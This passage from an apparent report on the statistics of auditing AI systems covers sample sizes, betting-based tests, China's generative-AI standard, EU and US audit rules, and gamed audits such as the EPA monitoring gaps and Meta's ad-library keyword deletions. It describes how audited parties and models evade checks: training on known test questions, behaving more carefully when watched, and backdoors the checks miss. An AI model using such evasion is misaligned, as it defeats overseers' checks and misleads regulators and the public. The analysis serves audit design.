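Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate of the violation rate. Suppose an auditor writes 50 different requests and makes 20 variants of each, for a total of 1,000 prompts. If r is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5 and the effective sample size is about 95. If all 1,000 prompts are variants of a single request and r is 0.9, the effective sample size is little more than one.

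When variants of the same prompt give correlated results, a clean sample is weaker evidence of a low violation rate. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent prompts without a violation would put the rate below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. With an effective sample of 95, the bound is about 3 percent. The auditor cannot estimate r, the correlation within a group of variants, from a clean sample because it has no violations to show how they cluster. A cautious auditor may therefore count each group as one case, which gives a bound of about 6 percent for 50 groups.

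Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. If the credit auditor reads 30 decisions from each of ten branches and r is only 0.05, the 300 decisions give about as much information as 122 independent ones. Reading three decisions from each of 100 branches raises that to about 273, though it may mean more travel or more requests for files. For the same reason, a provider that reports a million passed tests should have to say how many of them were really different.

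### Stopping an audit early

Auditors often want to look at results as they arrive, so that they can stop early if the provider is clearly in breach or continue if the result is borderline. Under a plan with an acceptance number of zero, the auditor can safely stop at the first confirmed violation, because the provider would fail anyway. Deciding when to stop is harder when the auditor compares rates, for instance to check whether a system approves two groups of applicants equally often.

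An ordinary statistical test has a fixed chance of a false alarm, often 5 percent, but only if the auditor chooses the sample size in advance and tests once. If the auditor instead tests ten separate batches and declares the system unfair as soon as one gives a positive result, a fair system has a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, chance of being declared unfair. Testing the same sample repeatedly as it grows causes a similar problem. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that an auditor who keeps testing without limit is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. An auditor who wants to please the provider can exploit the same effect by stopping when the results happen to look good.

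In Dodge and Romig's double sampling, the inspector fixes the rules beforehand. The batch passes if the first sample has few defects and fails if it has many. If the number is in between, the inspector takes another sample and judges both together. The calculated risks of passing a bad batch and failing a good one account for every path through the procedure. Double sampling settles clear cases quickly, but the inspector can't depart from the rules.

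Betting-based tests allow the auditor to stop at any time. Chugg and colleagues describe an imaginary sceptic who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the system is unfair. In the credit case, each round could compare the decisions on one applicant from each group. If the sceptic stakes 20 percent of the capital on the system favouring group A, the sceptic wins that amount when the system approves only the applicant from group A, loses it when the system approves only the applicant from group B, and otherwise keeps the same capital.

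If the system approves both groups equally often, no betting strategy makes money on average. The chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by a theorem known as Ville's inequality. An auditor who declares the system unfair only when the capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, however often they check the results and whenever the audit ends. The sceptic may use past results to adjust the stakes, but has to place each bet before seeing the next pair of decisions.

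If the system is unfair, the expected number of rounds before the auditor finds out is at most of the order of

(1/Δ²) log(1/(Δ²α)),

where Δ is the difference between the two approval rates. Halving the difference makes the audit a little more than four times as long. The auditor can also test whether the difference exceeds a tolerated amount, and the audit then takes longer the closer the true difference is to that amount.

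Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. They compared it with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. Repeating the permutation test after every batch without correction gave far too many false alarms. A correction for repeated testing reduced these but delayed the verdict. The betting test kept false alarms within the limit and almost always reached its verdict soonest for a given false-alarm rate.

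In another experiment, an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 rounds. The betting test's guarantee still held, but even the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded the intended false-alarm rate. The betting test is therefore useful for auditing a provider that updates its system during the audit, although it may never detect a difference that soon disappears.

### Following leads during an audit

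In the fairness audits, the auditor knew which two groups to compare. In other audits, the auditor often has to search for where the system fails, using early results to choose the next cases where failures seem likely. Zhou and colleagues observe that people who test AI systems this way often examine only 10 to 50 cases. This kind of search cannot establish the system's average performance, because the weighting described above requires the auditor to know how likely each case was to be selected, and an auditor who follows hunches usually does not know this.

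Zhou and colleagues test two null hypotheses, which are claims the auditor tries to reject. The "model's null" is that the system meets a performance threshold in every group that makes up at least a stated share of the population. If the auditor rejects it, the system falls below the threshold in at least one such group. The "auditor's null" is that, within a stated budget of cases, the auditor's strategy will have found failing groups and will keep drawing cases from them. If the auditor rejects it, the system has passed that particular audit.

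The auditor tests the model's null by betting. Suppose the threshold is 85 percent accuracy, and the auditor bets that the true accuracy in the chosen group is 75 percent. Each wrong answer multiplies the capital by 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88. If the true accuracy is 85 percent, the expected multiplier is exactly 1. If it is 50 percent, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 16 cases. The auditor can therefore prove a severe failure with few cases, but has to find the failing group first.

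Zhou and colleagues prove that until the auditor has used the whole budget, no valid test can declare a pass more often than its permitted error rate. Even if the search has found nothing so far, the next case might reveal a failing group.

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated systems that were weak in chemistry. An adaptive auditor learned from each result which questions the system was likely to get wrong. It found the weakness much more often than auditors with a fixed strategy, such as sampling evenly from all subjects and education levels. The best version of the test also adjusted its bets to the observed failure rate and allowed for the time the auditor spent learning. An auditor who knew the weak group from the start needed as few as 15 to 25 cases.

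The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts in 88 percent of them, above the threshold of 83 percent that Zhou and colleagues set. A test of the average would have missed that the system fell below the threshold in 11 of the 28 categories and agreed with the experts only 58 percent of the time in the worst one.

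The adaptive auditor did not know the accuracy of any category at the start. It made 20 random comparisons, then concentrated on the weak categories. With the best version of the betting test, it detected the failure more often and with fewer annotations than every alternative except an auditor who already knew which categories were weak.

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. In the simulations, auditors with fixed strategies often passed systems that had a serious weakness. These passes were statistically correct, because each auditor's null hypothesis concerns only whether that auditor would find the failure. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows that the whole system is sound only as the budget grows without limit, and only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing group that exists. A provider that chooses its own auditor has a reason to prefer one who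 searches badly.

A regulator should ask for evidence of the auditor's skill along with the result. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring that skill to future work, but their first experiment suggests a way to do it. The auditor could run the same strategy on several systems with planted weaknesses of different sizes and report how often the strategy finds them.

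## Minimum samples in laws and technical standards

Lawmakers can settle some of these questions in advance by prescribing a minimum sample, but few have done so for AI systems. The most detailed example is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard for services that generate text, images, audio or video. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The T in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, means that it is recommended rather than compulsory.

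### China's standard for generative AI

The standard applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public, mainly through services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. It supports providers' registration of such services with the authorities. It lists 31 types of risk. Many, such as gender discrimination, defamation and the disclosure of trade secrets, would worry regulators anywhere. Others are political, including incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image. A training item or a model's answer passes a check if it contains none of the risks that apply to it.

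The main text sets only two limits on violation rates. Providers must take a random sample from each data source before collecting from it and another afterwards, and they may not use the source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90 percent of the model's answers must pass. The sample sizes appear only in Appendix B, which describes how to assess compliance and bears the label "for reference". Its main numbers are these:

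| Cases | Minimum random sample | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96 percent pass |
| Training data, reviewed by software | 10 percent of each type | 98 percent pass |
| Model's answers, reviewed by hand | 1,000 test questions | 90 percent pass |
| Model's answers, reviewed by software | 1,000 test questions | 90 percent pass |
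| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Model refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Model refuses at most 5 percent |
| Open-source datasets (licences) | 10 percent | No defects |
| Purchases of commercial data (contracts and supporting papers) | 10 percent | No defects |
| Data the provider collected itself (collection records) | 1,000 items | No defects |
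| Users' input in the training data (permission records) | 10 percent or 1,000 items | No defects |

The two tests on refusal work as a pair. A model that refuses everything would pass the first and fail the second.

Most of these numbers come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. That document required the sample sizes and pass rates for training data, answers and refusals. The 2025 standard moved them into the reference appendix, so in principle a provider could use other sample sizes and still claim to meet the standard. The new numbers are stricter in one respect. The 2024 sample was 4,000 items from all the training data, while the sample in the appendix is 4,000 items of each type, or 16,000 for a model trained on text, images, audio and video.

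Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation of the standard, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

### What the Chinese samples can detect

In the language of acceptance sampling, the manual check of training data has a sample size of 4,000 and an acceptance number of 160. Its operating characteristic curve is steep:

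| True share of bad items | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3 percent | More than 99.9 percent |
| 3.5 percent | 96 percent |
| 4 percent | 52 percent |
| 4.5 percent | 7 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.2 percent |

This plan works well for telling data with 3 percent bad items from data with 5 percent. It is lenient when the true rate is at the 4 percent limit, because it compares the sample's rate with the limit and leaves no margin for chance. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 4 percent, an assessor could accept at most 139 bad items instead of 160.

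The check is almost useless against rare faults. If one training item in 100,000 has some dangerous property, a sample of 4,000 has only about a 4 percent chance of including one, even though a training set of a billion items would contain 10,000 of them. If the reviewers did find one, the data would still pass, because the plan tolerates 160 faulty items in the sample. For one rare fault, hidden triggers called backdoors that make a model misbehave, the standard has a separate instruction for providers to inspect their models regularly, but it sets no number of tests.

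The software check covers far more data. Ten percent of a billion items is 100 million, so chance error practically disappears, but the software can still miss bad items. If it recognises only half of them, a training set with 4 percent bad items will appear to have 2 percent and will just pass. Worse, the standard also requires providers to filter all training data before use, and it lists keywords and classification models among the methods for both the filtering and the check. If a provider uses the same software for both, the filtering will already have removed everything the software can recognise, and the check will find nothing wrong, however many bad items remain. The manual check is therefore much more informative, although it covers a tiny fraction of the data.

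For records, the appendix mostly sets the minimum sample as a percentage, which works as poorly for small populations here as it does in election recounts. Suppose a provider has bought data under 100 contracts and five of them are defective. A random sample of ten contracts has about a 42 percent chance of including a defective one. The assessor would have to read 45 to raise that chance to 95 percent. Reading all 100 would be little burden for a company that trains large models, so it is unclear why the appendix requires only ten.

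Where the appendix allows a choice between 10 percent and 1,000 items, a large provider will choose 1,000. By the rule of three, a sample of 1,000 with no violations is compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.3 percent. If the provider trained on ten million user messages, up to 30,000 of them could lack a record of permission.

The appendix is also stricter about some violations than others. It accepts up to 160 items with illegal or harmful content in a sample of 4,000. In another sample of 4,000, it accepts no item that contains personal information without the person's consent or another legal basis. If one training item in 1,000 violated that rule, the data would fail about 98 percent of the time. The assessor examines only 100 items for signs that their owner had forbidden collection, for instance in a website's file listing what automated programs may not copy. If 3 percent of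 the items the provider collected itself broke that rule, about one sample in twenty would still contain no violations.

### The test questions

In the appendix's tests of a model's answers, the assessor draws 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000. If the bank has exactly 2,000 questions, a model that mishandles 8 percent of them almost always passes, while one that mishandles 12 percent passes less than 1 percent of the time. These failure rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the questions should probe the 31 risks and so are much more likely than a typical request to provoke a bad answer. The tests also measure the model's raw output, before any filter the provider adds.

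The 90 percent applies to all the risks together, so a model can fail badly on a few of them and still pass. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Suppose the bank has only 50 questions on each of the 17, and a model answers every question about three of them badly. Those 150 questions make up 7.5 percent of the bank, so the model will almost certainly pass if it answers everything else properly.

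The refusal test would catch that model if it answered every forbidden question about the same three risks, but it would probably miss a model that did so for only one risk. The bank of questions that a model should refuse may be as small as 500, with 20 on each risk. A model that answers all 20 on one risk and refuses the rest passes about 95 percent of the time.

A separate limit for each risk would close these gaps. If the assessor asked 50 questions about each of the 31 risks, or 1,550 in total, and allowed five bad answers per risk, a model that mishandled 20 percent of the questions on any one risk would fail about 95 percent of the time. Separate limits would also produce more false alarms. A model that mishandled 5 percent of the questions on every risk would pass each test 96 percent of the time, but with 31 tests it would have about a 70 percent chance of failing at least one. To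 reduce false alarms, the assessor could retest any failed risk with new questions, under a rule fixed beforehand.

All these calculations assume an honest draw from a sound set of questions. The 2025 standard does not specify who draws the sample. It lists the question bank among the preparations for an assessment, but does not specify who must build it. In 2024, TC260 required the provider to build the bank and allowed it to carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If the provider did the assessment itself, the people responsible, including the company's legal representative, had to sign the report. The signatures give named people a reason to be careful, but the audited party still writes the questions, selects from them and marks the answers.

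The model may also have already practised on the test questions. Under the 2025 standard, providers may build a bank of risky questions during training, use it to improve the model and then test again. The standard does not require a different bank for the final assessment, so a model that has learned good answers to 2,000 known questions can pass easily while handling new ones poorly. The appendix calls for updating the bank at least once a month, which helps only if the new questions differ from the old ones and the developers have not trained on them. Since the standard also serves as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators, the obvious remedy is for one of them to supply its own questions, and the sample size could stay at 1,000.

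The provider has even more freedom when it screens data sources, because neither the main text nor the appendix says how many items to sample from each source. Suppose 10 percent of a website's content is illegal. A provider that checks 20 random pages, and rejects the site if more than 5 percent of them are illegal, will accept it about 39 percent of the time. If it checked 1,000 pages, it would almost never accept the site. Appendix B has the assessor read 10 percent of the records of these checks, which would reveal a missing record or an ignored result, but would reveal that a sample was too small only if the assessor thought to check its size.

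### European minimums for cars and medical devices

After Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light, the European Union (2018) adopted Regulation 2018/858, which requires each member state to carry out at least one test a year for every 40,000 newly registered motor vehicles, with a minimum of five tests. An authority that carries out more than five must devote at least 20 percent of the required minimum to full emissions tests. A country with 2.8 million new registrations must therefore carry out at least 70 tests a year, at least 14 of them full emissions tests.

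That is one test for every 40,000 cars, or 0.0025 percent. The fraction matters less than it seems because cars of the same type share a design and will usually pass or fail together, so the relevant population is the types on the market. Suppose 5 percent of types break the emissions rules and an authority picks types at random. With 14 tests, it has about a 51 percent chance of testing a violator. A small country that does only five tests would have a 23 percent chance, even if all five were for emissions. But the authorities have to share their results, so the total across the Union matters more. Ten million registrations would mean about 250 tests, including about 50 for emissions. If chosen at random, those 50 would have about a 92 percent chance of including a violator.

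The regulation calls for "statistically relevant samples" but does not define the term. Authorities must also consider risk and substantiated complaints when they choose what to test. When an authority selects by risk, it can estimate how common violations are only if it records each type's chance of selection.

The vehicle rules are much stricter than the Chinese standard about who draws the sample. National authorities run the tests. The European Commission can also run its own, and manufacturers must then supply the production vehicles it selects. The Commission may not hire the laboratory that tested the vehicle type for its original approval.

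Medical devices are closer to AI, partly because some of them contain it. To sell a medium- or high-risk device in the European Union, a manufacturer needs certification from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for this purpose. For many medium-risk devices, the notified body reads only a sample of the technical files, which document how each device works and why it is safe. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which the member states' authorities cooperate, explains the sampling rules in its *Guidance on sampling of MDR Class IIa / Class IIb* (2019).

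The notified body first sorts the devices into groups of similar products. Before issuing a certificate, it reads the file of at least one representative device per group. Afterwards it reads at least one file a year. Over the life of the certificate, which is at most five years, it should cover 15 percent of the devices in every group. The guidance allowed 5 percent for the first certificate under the current law. Van Garsse reports in *Revision of MDCG 2019-13 released* that since December 2024 notified bodies may use the 5 percent minimum for later certificates too, until a full revision of the guidance appears.

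Team-NB (2022), the European association of notified bodies, gives an example in which 5 percent of a group means three files and 15 percent means seven. A group of 45 devices would fit those numbers. If five of its files had serious defects, a random sample of three would include at least one of them about 30 percent of the time, and a sample of seven about 59 percent.

MDCG tells the notified body to choose files by criteria such as new technology, intended purpose and the results of earlier assessments, rather than at random, and to document its reasons. If its judgement is good, it will do better than these figures suggest. The guidance also requires a review of each selected file as thorough as for the riskiest devices. Some products are exempt from sampling because notified bodies must read every file, including those for all self-tests and most implants in the classes concerned.

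These rules matter for AI because European law combines device rules with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. According to MDCG (2025), AI in a medical device counts as high-risk under the AI Act if it is a safety component or the device itself, and if a notified body has to assess it. This includes the medium-risk classes in which notified bodies sample files. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the sampling rules still apply to AI devices under the same guidance.

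A manufacturer may therefore add an AI tool to a group that the notified body has already sampled, and sell it before anyone outside the company has read its file. Under a 5 percent rule, the certificate may well expire before anyone does. New technology gets priority in sampling, so the file for the first AI product in a group is less likely to go unread than the file for the tenth. Reading the file is also only a partial check, because the assessor learns how the manufacturer tested the software but doesn't sample the tool's decisions about patients.

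### Audit duties without a sample size

The AI Act sets no minimum sample size. It requires the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on AI devices refers to "a sample of adequate size" and leaves further detail to technical standards and Commission guidelines. The Act lets providers assess their own compliance for many high-risk systems outside product law, including those that score credit applicants. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke failures, but the Act does not state how many attempts are enough.

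The Digital Services Act goes further by requiring the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Under the Commission's rules for these audits, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, the auditor must choose a sample size and method that make the sample representative, taking into account changes in the service during the year, the personalisation of its algorithms and the concerns of groups such as minors. These instructions are sensible, and an auditor who sampled only the first weeks of the year would violate them. But the regulation sets neither a minimum sample size nor a detection probability, so two auditors could follow it with samples of 100 and 10,000.

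American lawmakers have mostly written rules about procedures and institutions. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to publish and follow safety protocols, but lets the developers decide how many tests to run. In California, two bills from 2025 proposed rules for auditing. SB 813 would have created independent organisations to certify AI systems or their developers, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither bill, as introduced, set a minimum sample.

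### A numerical limit on housing ads

The US Justice Department accused Meta, the owner of Facebook, of discrimination in how its algorithms chose which users saw housing ads. In a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to build a system to reduce the differences between the users an advertiser had made eligible to see an ad and the users who actually saw it. The parties agreed in January 2023 that, by the end of that year, the difference by sex had to be at most 10 percent for 91.7 percent of the housing ads covered, and the difference by estimated race or ethnicity had to be at most 10 percent for 81 percent of them. The consulting firm Guidehouse was to verify the results as an outside reviewer.

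These numbers limit the violation rate rather than prescribe a sample size. The system that delivers the ads also records who saw them, so Meta could calculate the differences for every ad, with no sampling error. The outcome then depends on whether the records are accurate, which the reviewer could check, and whether the target measures the right thing.

Imana, Shen and colleagues examined that second point in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) and found several weaknesses in the settlement's terms. The settlement counts how often users see an ad, rather than how many different people see it. Meta can also meet the target by showing ads to fewer people in the better-served group, without reaching anyone new in the other. And it can choose to apply the correction only to small advertisers, since the 8.3 percent of ads that are allowed to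 exceed the limit for sex could in theory include the biggest campaigns, which reach the most people.

Imana and colleagues then bought real ads on Meta's platform, using only the tools available to any advertiser, and compared delivery with and without the new system. The system reduced the differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person. An advertiser with a fixed budget therefore reached fewer people, and users saw fewer opportunities. They also tried a simpler method of their own, which met the aims of the settlement while reaching more people in all groups at a lower cost.

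A reviewer could have correctly confirmed that Meta had met both targets and still missed this. The outside experiment found it because Imana and colleagues were free to measure something the settlement did not mention.

### Fixed minimums or the auditor's judgement

The strongest argument for a fixed minimum is that the audited party often pays the auditor. Each additional case costs money, so a company that wants a cheap audit that reports few problems will prefer an auditor who reads few cases. If the law requires 1,000 cases, every auditor has to include that work in their price. As with election recounts, a fixed number is also easier to enforce than a requirement that the sample be "representative" or "adequate", which a regulator needs statisticians to judge.

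A fixed minimum can be badly wrong for a particular case. If a provider has only 20 datasets, for example, a 10 percent minimum requires the auditor to check just two. A minimum set by statute is also slow to change, and auditors who compete on price will probably check no more than it requires.

The current dispute over medical devices involves the same trade-off. MedTech Europe (2025), which represents manufacturers, argues that the present sampling of files for laboratory tests adds little value. The Commission proposed reforming the device rules in December 2025. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the proposal would concentrate assessments on representative devices, and for some well-established technologies one device would represent a whole category. Arthur Cox, another law firm, reports that for certain devices notified bodies would review files after certification only when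 concerns arise.

The notified bodies object that lighter surveillance could put patients at risk, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision*. Their own proposal (Team-NB, 2026) would let the intensity of surveillance depend on risk but keep every certified device under surveillance, with tools including unannounced audits and samples of both files and products. Both sides have a financial interest, since manufacturers pay for the reviews and notified bodies earn the fees.

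The notified bodies have the better argument about reviews that start only when concerns arise, since these depend on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. If a diagnostic program misses a disease slightly more often in one group of patients, no single doctor is likely to notice. A small random sample of files and products would also cover devices that nobody has complained about. For the remaining reviews, a uniform 15 percent is probably a poor rule, because it samples every group of devices at the same rate regardless of risk.

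The case for a legal minimum sample size in audits of AI systems is strongest where the audited party chooses the auditor, as under the Digital Services Act. The minimum should depend on the kind of population. Where there are only a few dozen contracts, datasets or files, the law could require the auditor to read them all. For large populations, such as decisions or training items, it could set a detection target. The auditor could still add cases wherever something looked suspicious.

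Who selects the cases deserves at least as much attention as how many are selected. Requiring an outsider to write the questions and draw the sample would improve the Chinese appendix more than raising the number of questions from 1,000 to 10,000.

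## Audits whose time, place or method can be predicted

An independent auditor learns little from a random sample if the audited party knows the selection in advance. A check is predictable if the party knows, before the auditor selects or examines anything, when or where the check will happen or what search the auditor will use.

### What prediction costs the auditor

Suppose the credit provider, whose decisions are unlawful 1 percent of the time, learns which 300 applications the auditor will examine. It takes care over those and prevents a share r of the violations that the sample would otherwise have contained. Each sampled case then reveals a violation with probability (1 − r)p instead of p, and the detection probability falls to about

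1 − (1 − (1 − r)p)^n.

| Share of sampled violations prevented (r) | Detection probability with 300 cases | Cases needed for 95 percent detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 percent | 299 |
| 50 percent | 78 percent | 598 |
| 90 percent | 26 percent | 2,995 |
| 100 percent | 0 | No sample is large enough |

On average, the sample would have contained three violations, so even at r = 0.9 the provider gives up fewer than three of its 1,000 unlawful decisions.

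The arithmetic is the same as for reviewers who overlook violations, with 1 − r in place of the sensitivity. A second reviewer can find violations that the first one missed, but a second review finds nothing here because the sampled decisions really are lawful. The auditor therefore cannot estimate r from the sample. By the rule of three, 300 clean decisions normally put the violation rate below 1 percent. If r is 0.9, the same sample is compatible with a rate of 10 percent, and if r is 1, it is compatible with any rate.

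A vaguer prediction is less useful to the provider. If the provider knows only that the auditor will sample from December, it has to comply for the whole month. That protects about a twelfth of the applicants, but the auditor learns nothing about the other eleven months.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The best evidence that organisations exploit a known schedule comes from air pollution monitoring. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) long allowed many monitoring stations to measure airborne particles on only one day in six, and published the dates a year ahead. The EPA uses the readings to decide whether counties meet national standards. Factories in a county that fails face stricter controls, and prolonged failure can block highway projects.

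*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to estimate particle pollution on the other five days. The estimates are based on how much the particles weaken sunlight, and each covers a square of 10 by 10 kilometres. Around 1,193 stations in 563 counties, between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was on average 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, which is about the difference between weekdays and weekends.

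Hardly anything else in the weather or the economy follows a six-day cycle, so the calendar is the obvious explanation, and Zou tested it. The gap did not appear around stations that measured every day, or around stations that mostly followed the same calendar but measured hazardous pollutants with no legal limit. Zou also found 490 cases where a one-day-in-six station closed. The gap around those stations had been about 2.1 percent, and it disappeared once they closed.

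The gap averaged 1.6 percent, but it exceeded 7 percent when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit. Zou found no gap when the level had been far below the limit.

It is less clear who was responsible. Zou suspects that local governments played a part, since they follow the readings closely and suffer if the county fails. Many issue warnings when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and save energy. The 6,232 warnings studied were about 10 percent more likely to start on monitored days, but that is only about 100 extra warnings in ten years, too few to explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which usually have spare capacity and so could shift production between days. This is a correlation, and Zou did not observe any factory shifting its production.

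The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with weaker methods. It compared pollution estimates for days when stations were on and off. Of 423 stations with intermittent schedules, 151 had significantly worse air on average when they were off, and 17 had significantly worse air when they were on. In a separate analysis, pollution around stations that measured one day in three was about 9 percent higher on their days off, whereas Zou had found no significant gap for that schedule. The result for stations that measured one day in six was inconclusive.

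These figures should be treated with caution because the national analysis did not adjust for other influences on pollution, and neither analysis excluded wildfires. The inspectors also found a gap of about 4 percent around daily stations, which the calendar cannot explain because those stations have no scheduled days off. The inspectors suggested that state agencies might schedule maintenance for days when they expect bad air, but found no improper conduct at any particular station. The EPA responded that its own analyses did not support the findings but, according to its Office of Inspector General, did not share those analyses.

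### A recount of precincts chosen in advance

Prediction is easiest when the audited party makes the selection itself. In a recount, Ohio law required each county to count a random 3 percent of its ballots by hand. If the result differed from the machine count, Salon (2007) explains, officials had to test a second random sample, and if that also raised questions, they had to count every ballot by hand. After the presidential election of 2004, a full count in Cuyahoga County would have meant 687,000 ballots and perhaps months of work, according to Cleveland Magazine's *voters win! voters win!*

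More than 100 people came to watch the ballot count on 16 December 2004. Officials counted the ballots of 37 precincts, found no problems and did not hold a countywide hand recount, according to Cleveland Scene's *Guilt by Association*. A special prosecutor later alleged that staff had secretly counted ballots beforehand and replaced the precincts that did not match the official count with ones that did.

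In 2007 a jury convicted two election workers and acquitted a third. The judge left the two free pending an appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Election workers sentenced in Ohio recount*. The Plain Dealer reported that the defendants said they had followed long-established methods approved by the county prosecutor's office. The special prosecutor did not claim that the rigging had affected the outcome of the election, and suggested that the workers wanted to avoid the work of a full count.

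If 5 percent of precincts had contained a discrepancy, a random sample of 37 would have included at least one about 85 percent of the time. According to the prosecution, the chance was zero (the case r = 1). The observers could see that the staff were counting correctly, but not how the 37 precincts had been chosen. A public draw on the morning of the count would have been far harder to rig. The rule also gave honest but overworked officials a reason to cheat, because the people who chose the sample would have had to do the extra work if the sample failed.

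### Searches that a company can repeat

An auditor's method can be as predictable as the date of an audit. Meta maintains the Ad Library, a public, searchable database of ads on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 Japanese regulators used it to see how easily they could find fraudulent ads, such as fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. According to internal documents that Reuters describes in *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find such ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms.

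The documents describe the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of that week. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the requirement. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries, which one document describes as "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

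Meta rejects this interpretation. Its spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library is not misleading and that suggesting otherwise is "disingenuous". He said that the company also removes these ads from its systems as a whole, and that its teams regularly check the library because fewer scam ads there mean fewer on the platform. He said that verification is one of many measures and works best alongside others that have more effect, and that 70 percent of Meta's revenue already comes from advertisers it considers verified. He disputed that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and said that its work with regulators was part of a broader effort against scams. He said that this effort had succeeded, that Meta had set global targets for reducing scams, and that user reports of them had fallen by 50 percent in the past year, even though scammers keep looking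 for ways around its defences.

Fewer results for a known list of searches do not show that there are fewer scam ads overall. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam ads, and 500 of them match the terms that regulators use. If the company deletes those 500, the regulators find none, but 9,500 remain. Stone is right that the deleted ads can no longer defraud anyone. The fall in user reports is better evidence of an overall decline, because it does not depend on what regulators search for, although users report only the scams they recognise.

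A company can also change the system itself while outsiders are studying it. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) report in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarization on the platform. A company may have good reasons for such a change, and its timing alone does not prove an intent to mislead, but the results may not apply to the algorithm that users had before or after the study. An auditor can reduce this problem by requiring a dated record of all changes and by sampling from periods before the company knew of the audit.

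### Making checks harder to predict

The simplest remedy is to choose the time at random, but a random schedule can still become predictable. Suppose an auditor promises one visit per quarter, in a random week. If the visit falls in the second week, the provider knows that no visit will come in the remaining eleven. The auditor can avoid this by giving every week a separate 1 in 13 chance of a visit. This still averages one visit per quarter, but about 35 percent of quarters pass without any. If that is unacceptable, the auditor can guarantee one visit per quarter and keep a chance of another in every later week.

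Random timing can also be expensive. At the stations Zou studied, a technician had to collect a filter and send it to a laboratory, which is hard to organise at short notice. The EPA could have drawn random dates for the whole year in advance, but Zou doubts that local governments would have kept them secret from polluters.

Auditors can also check more often. Zou found a gap of less than 0.3 percent around stations that measured one day in three. This suggests that doubling the frequency removed most of the gaming, although later figures from the EPA's inspectors suggest the opposite. Daily measurement leaves no unmonitored days to exploit, but it cost about $41,000 per station per year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. Across roughly 600 stations, measuring one day in six instead of daily saved about $12 million a year.

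Even continuous measurement can fail if the audited party sees the results as they arrive. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a company in Texas that received readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes. A news organisation reported that the company used them to adjust its emissions so that the monitor would detect less. Oklahoma withdrew similar access from the company's facility there after receiving the same kind of allegation.

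Short notice helps when hiding a violation takes longer than the notice period. The IAEA does some of its nuclear inspections at short notice or unannounced. If a data centre's owner would need a week to bring back diverted chips, giving a day's notice works almost as well for the auditor as giving none. But a provider that can switch its system to a more careful version within a minute needs hardly any warning. Short notice also means that honest parties have to admit inspectors at inconvenient times and protect confidential material without much preparation. The auditor needs a legal right of entry and staff who can travel quickly.

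If the party can predict the method, the auditor has to vary it. New keywords would have helped the Japanese regulators only until Meta added them to its list. A random draw from all the ads shown in Japan would have been better, because Meta could have prepared for it only by cleaning up all of them. Changing the method makes results harder to compare over time, since a fall in violations may mean only that the new method finds fewer. The auditor can therefore use a fixed method for part of the sample and vary the method for the rest. If the provider removes every violation from 200 predictable cases but cannot predict the other 100, the auditor still has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one violation when the violation rate is 1 percent.

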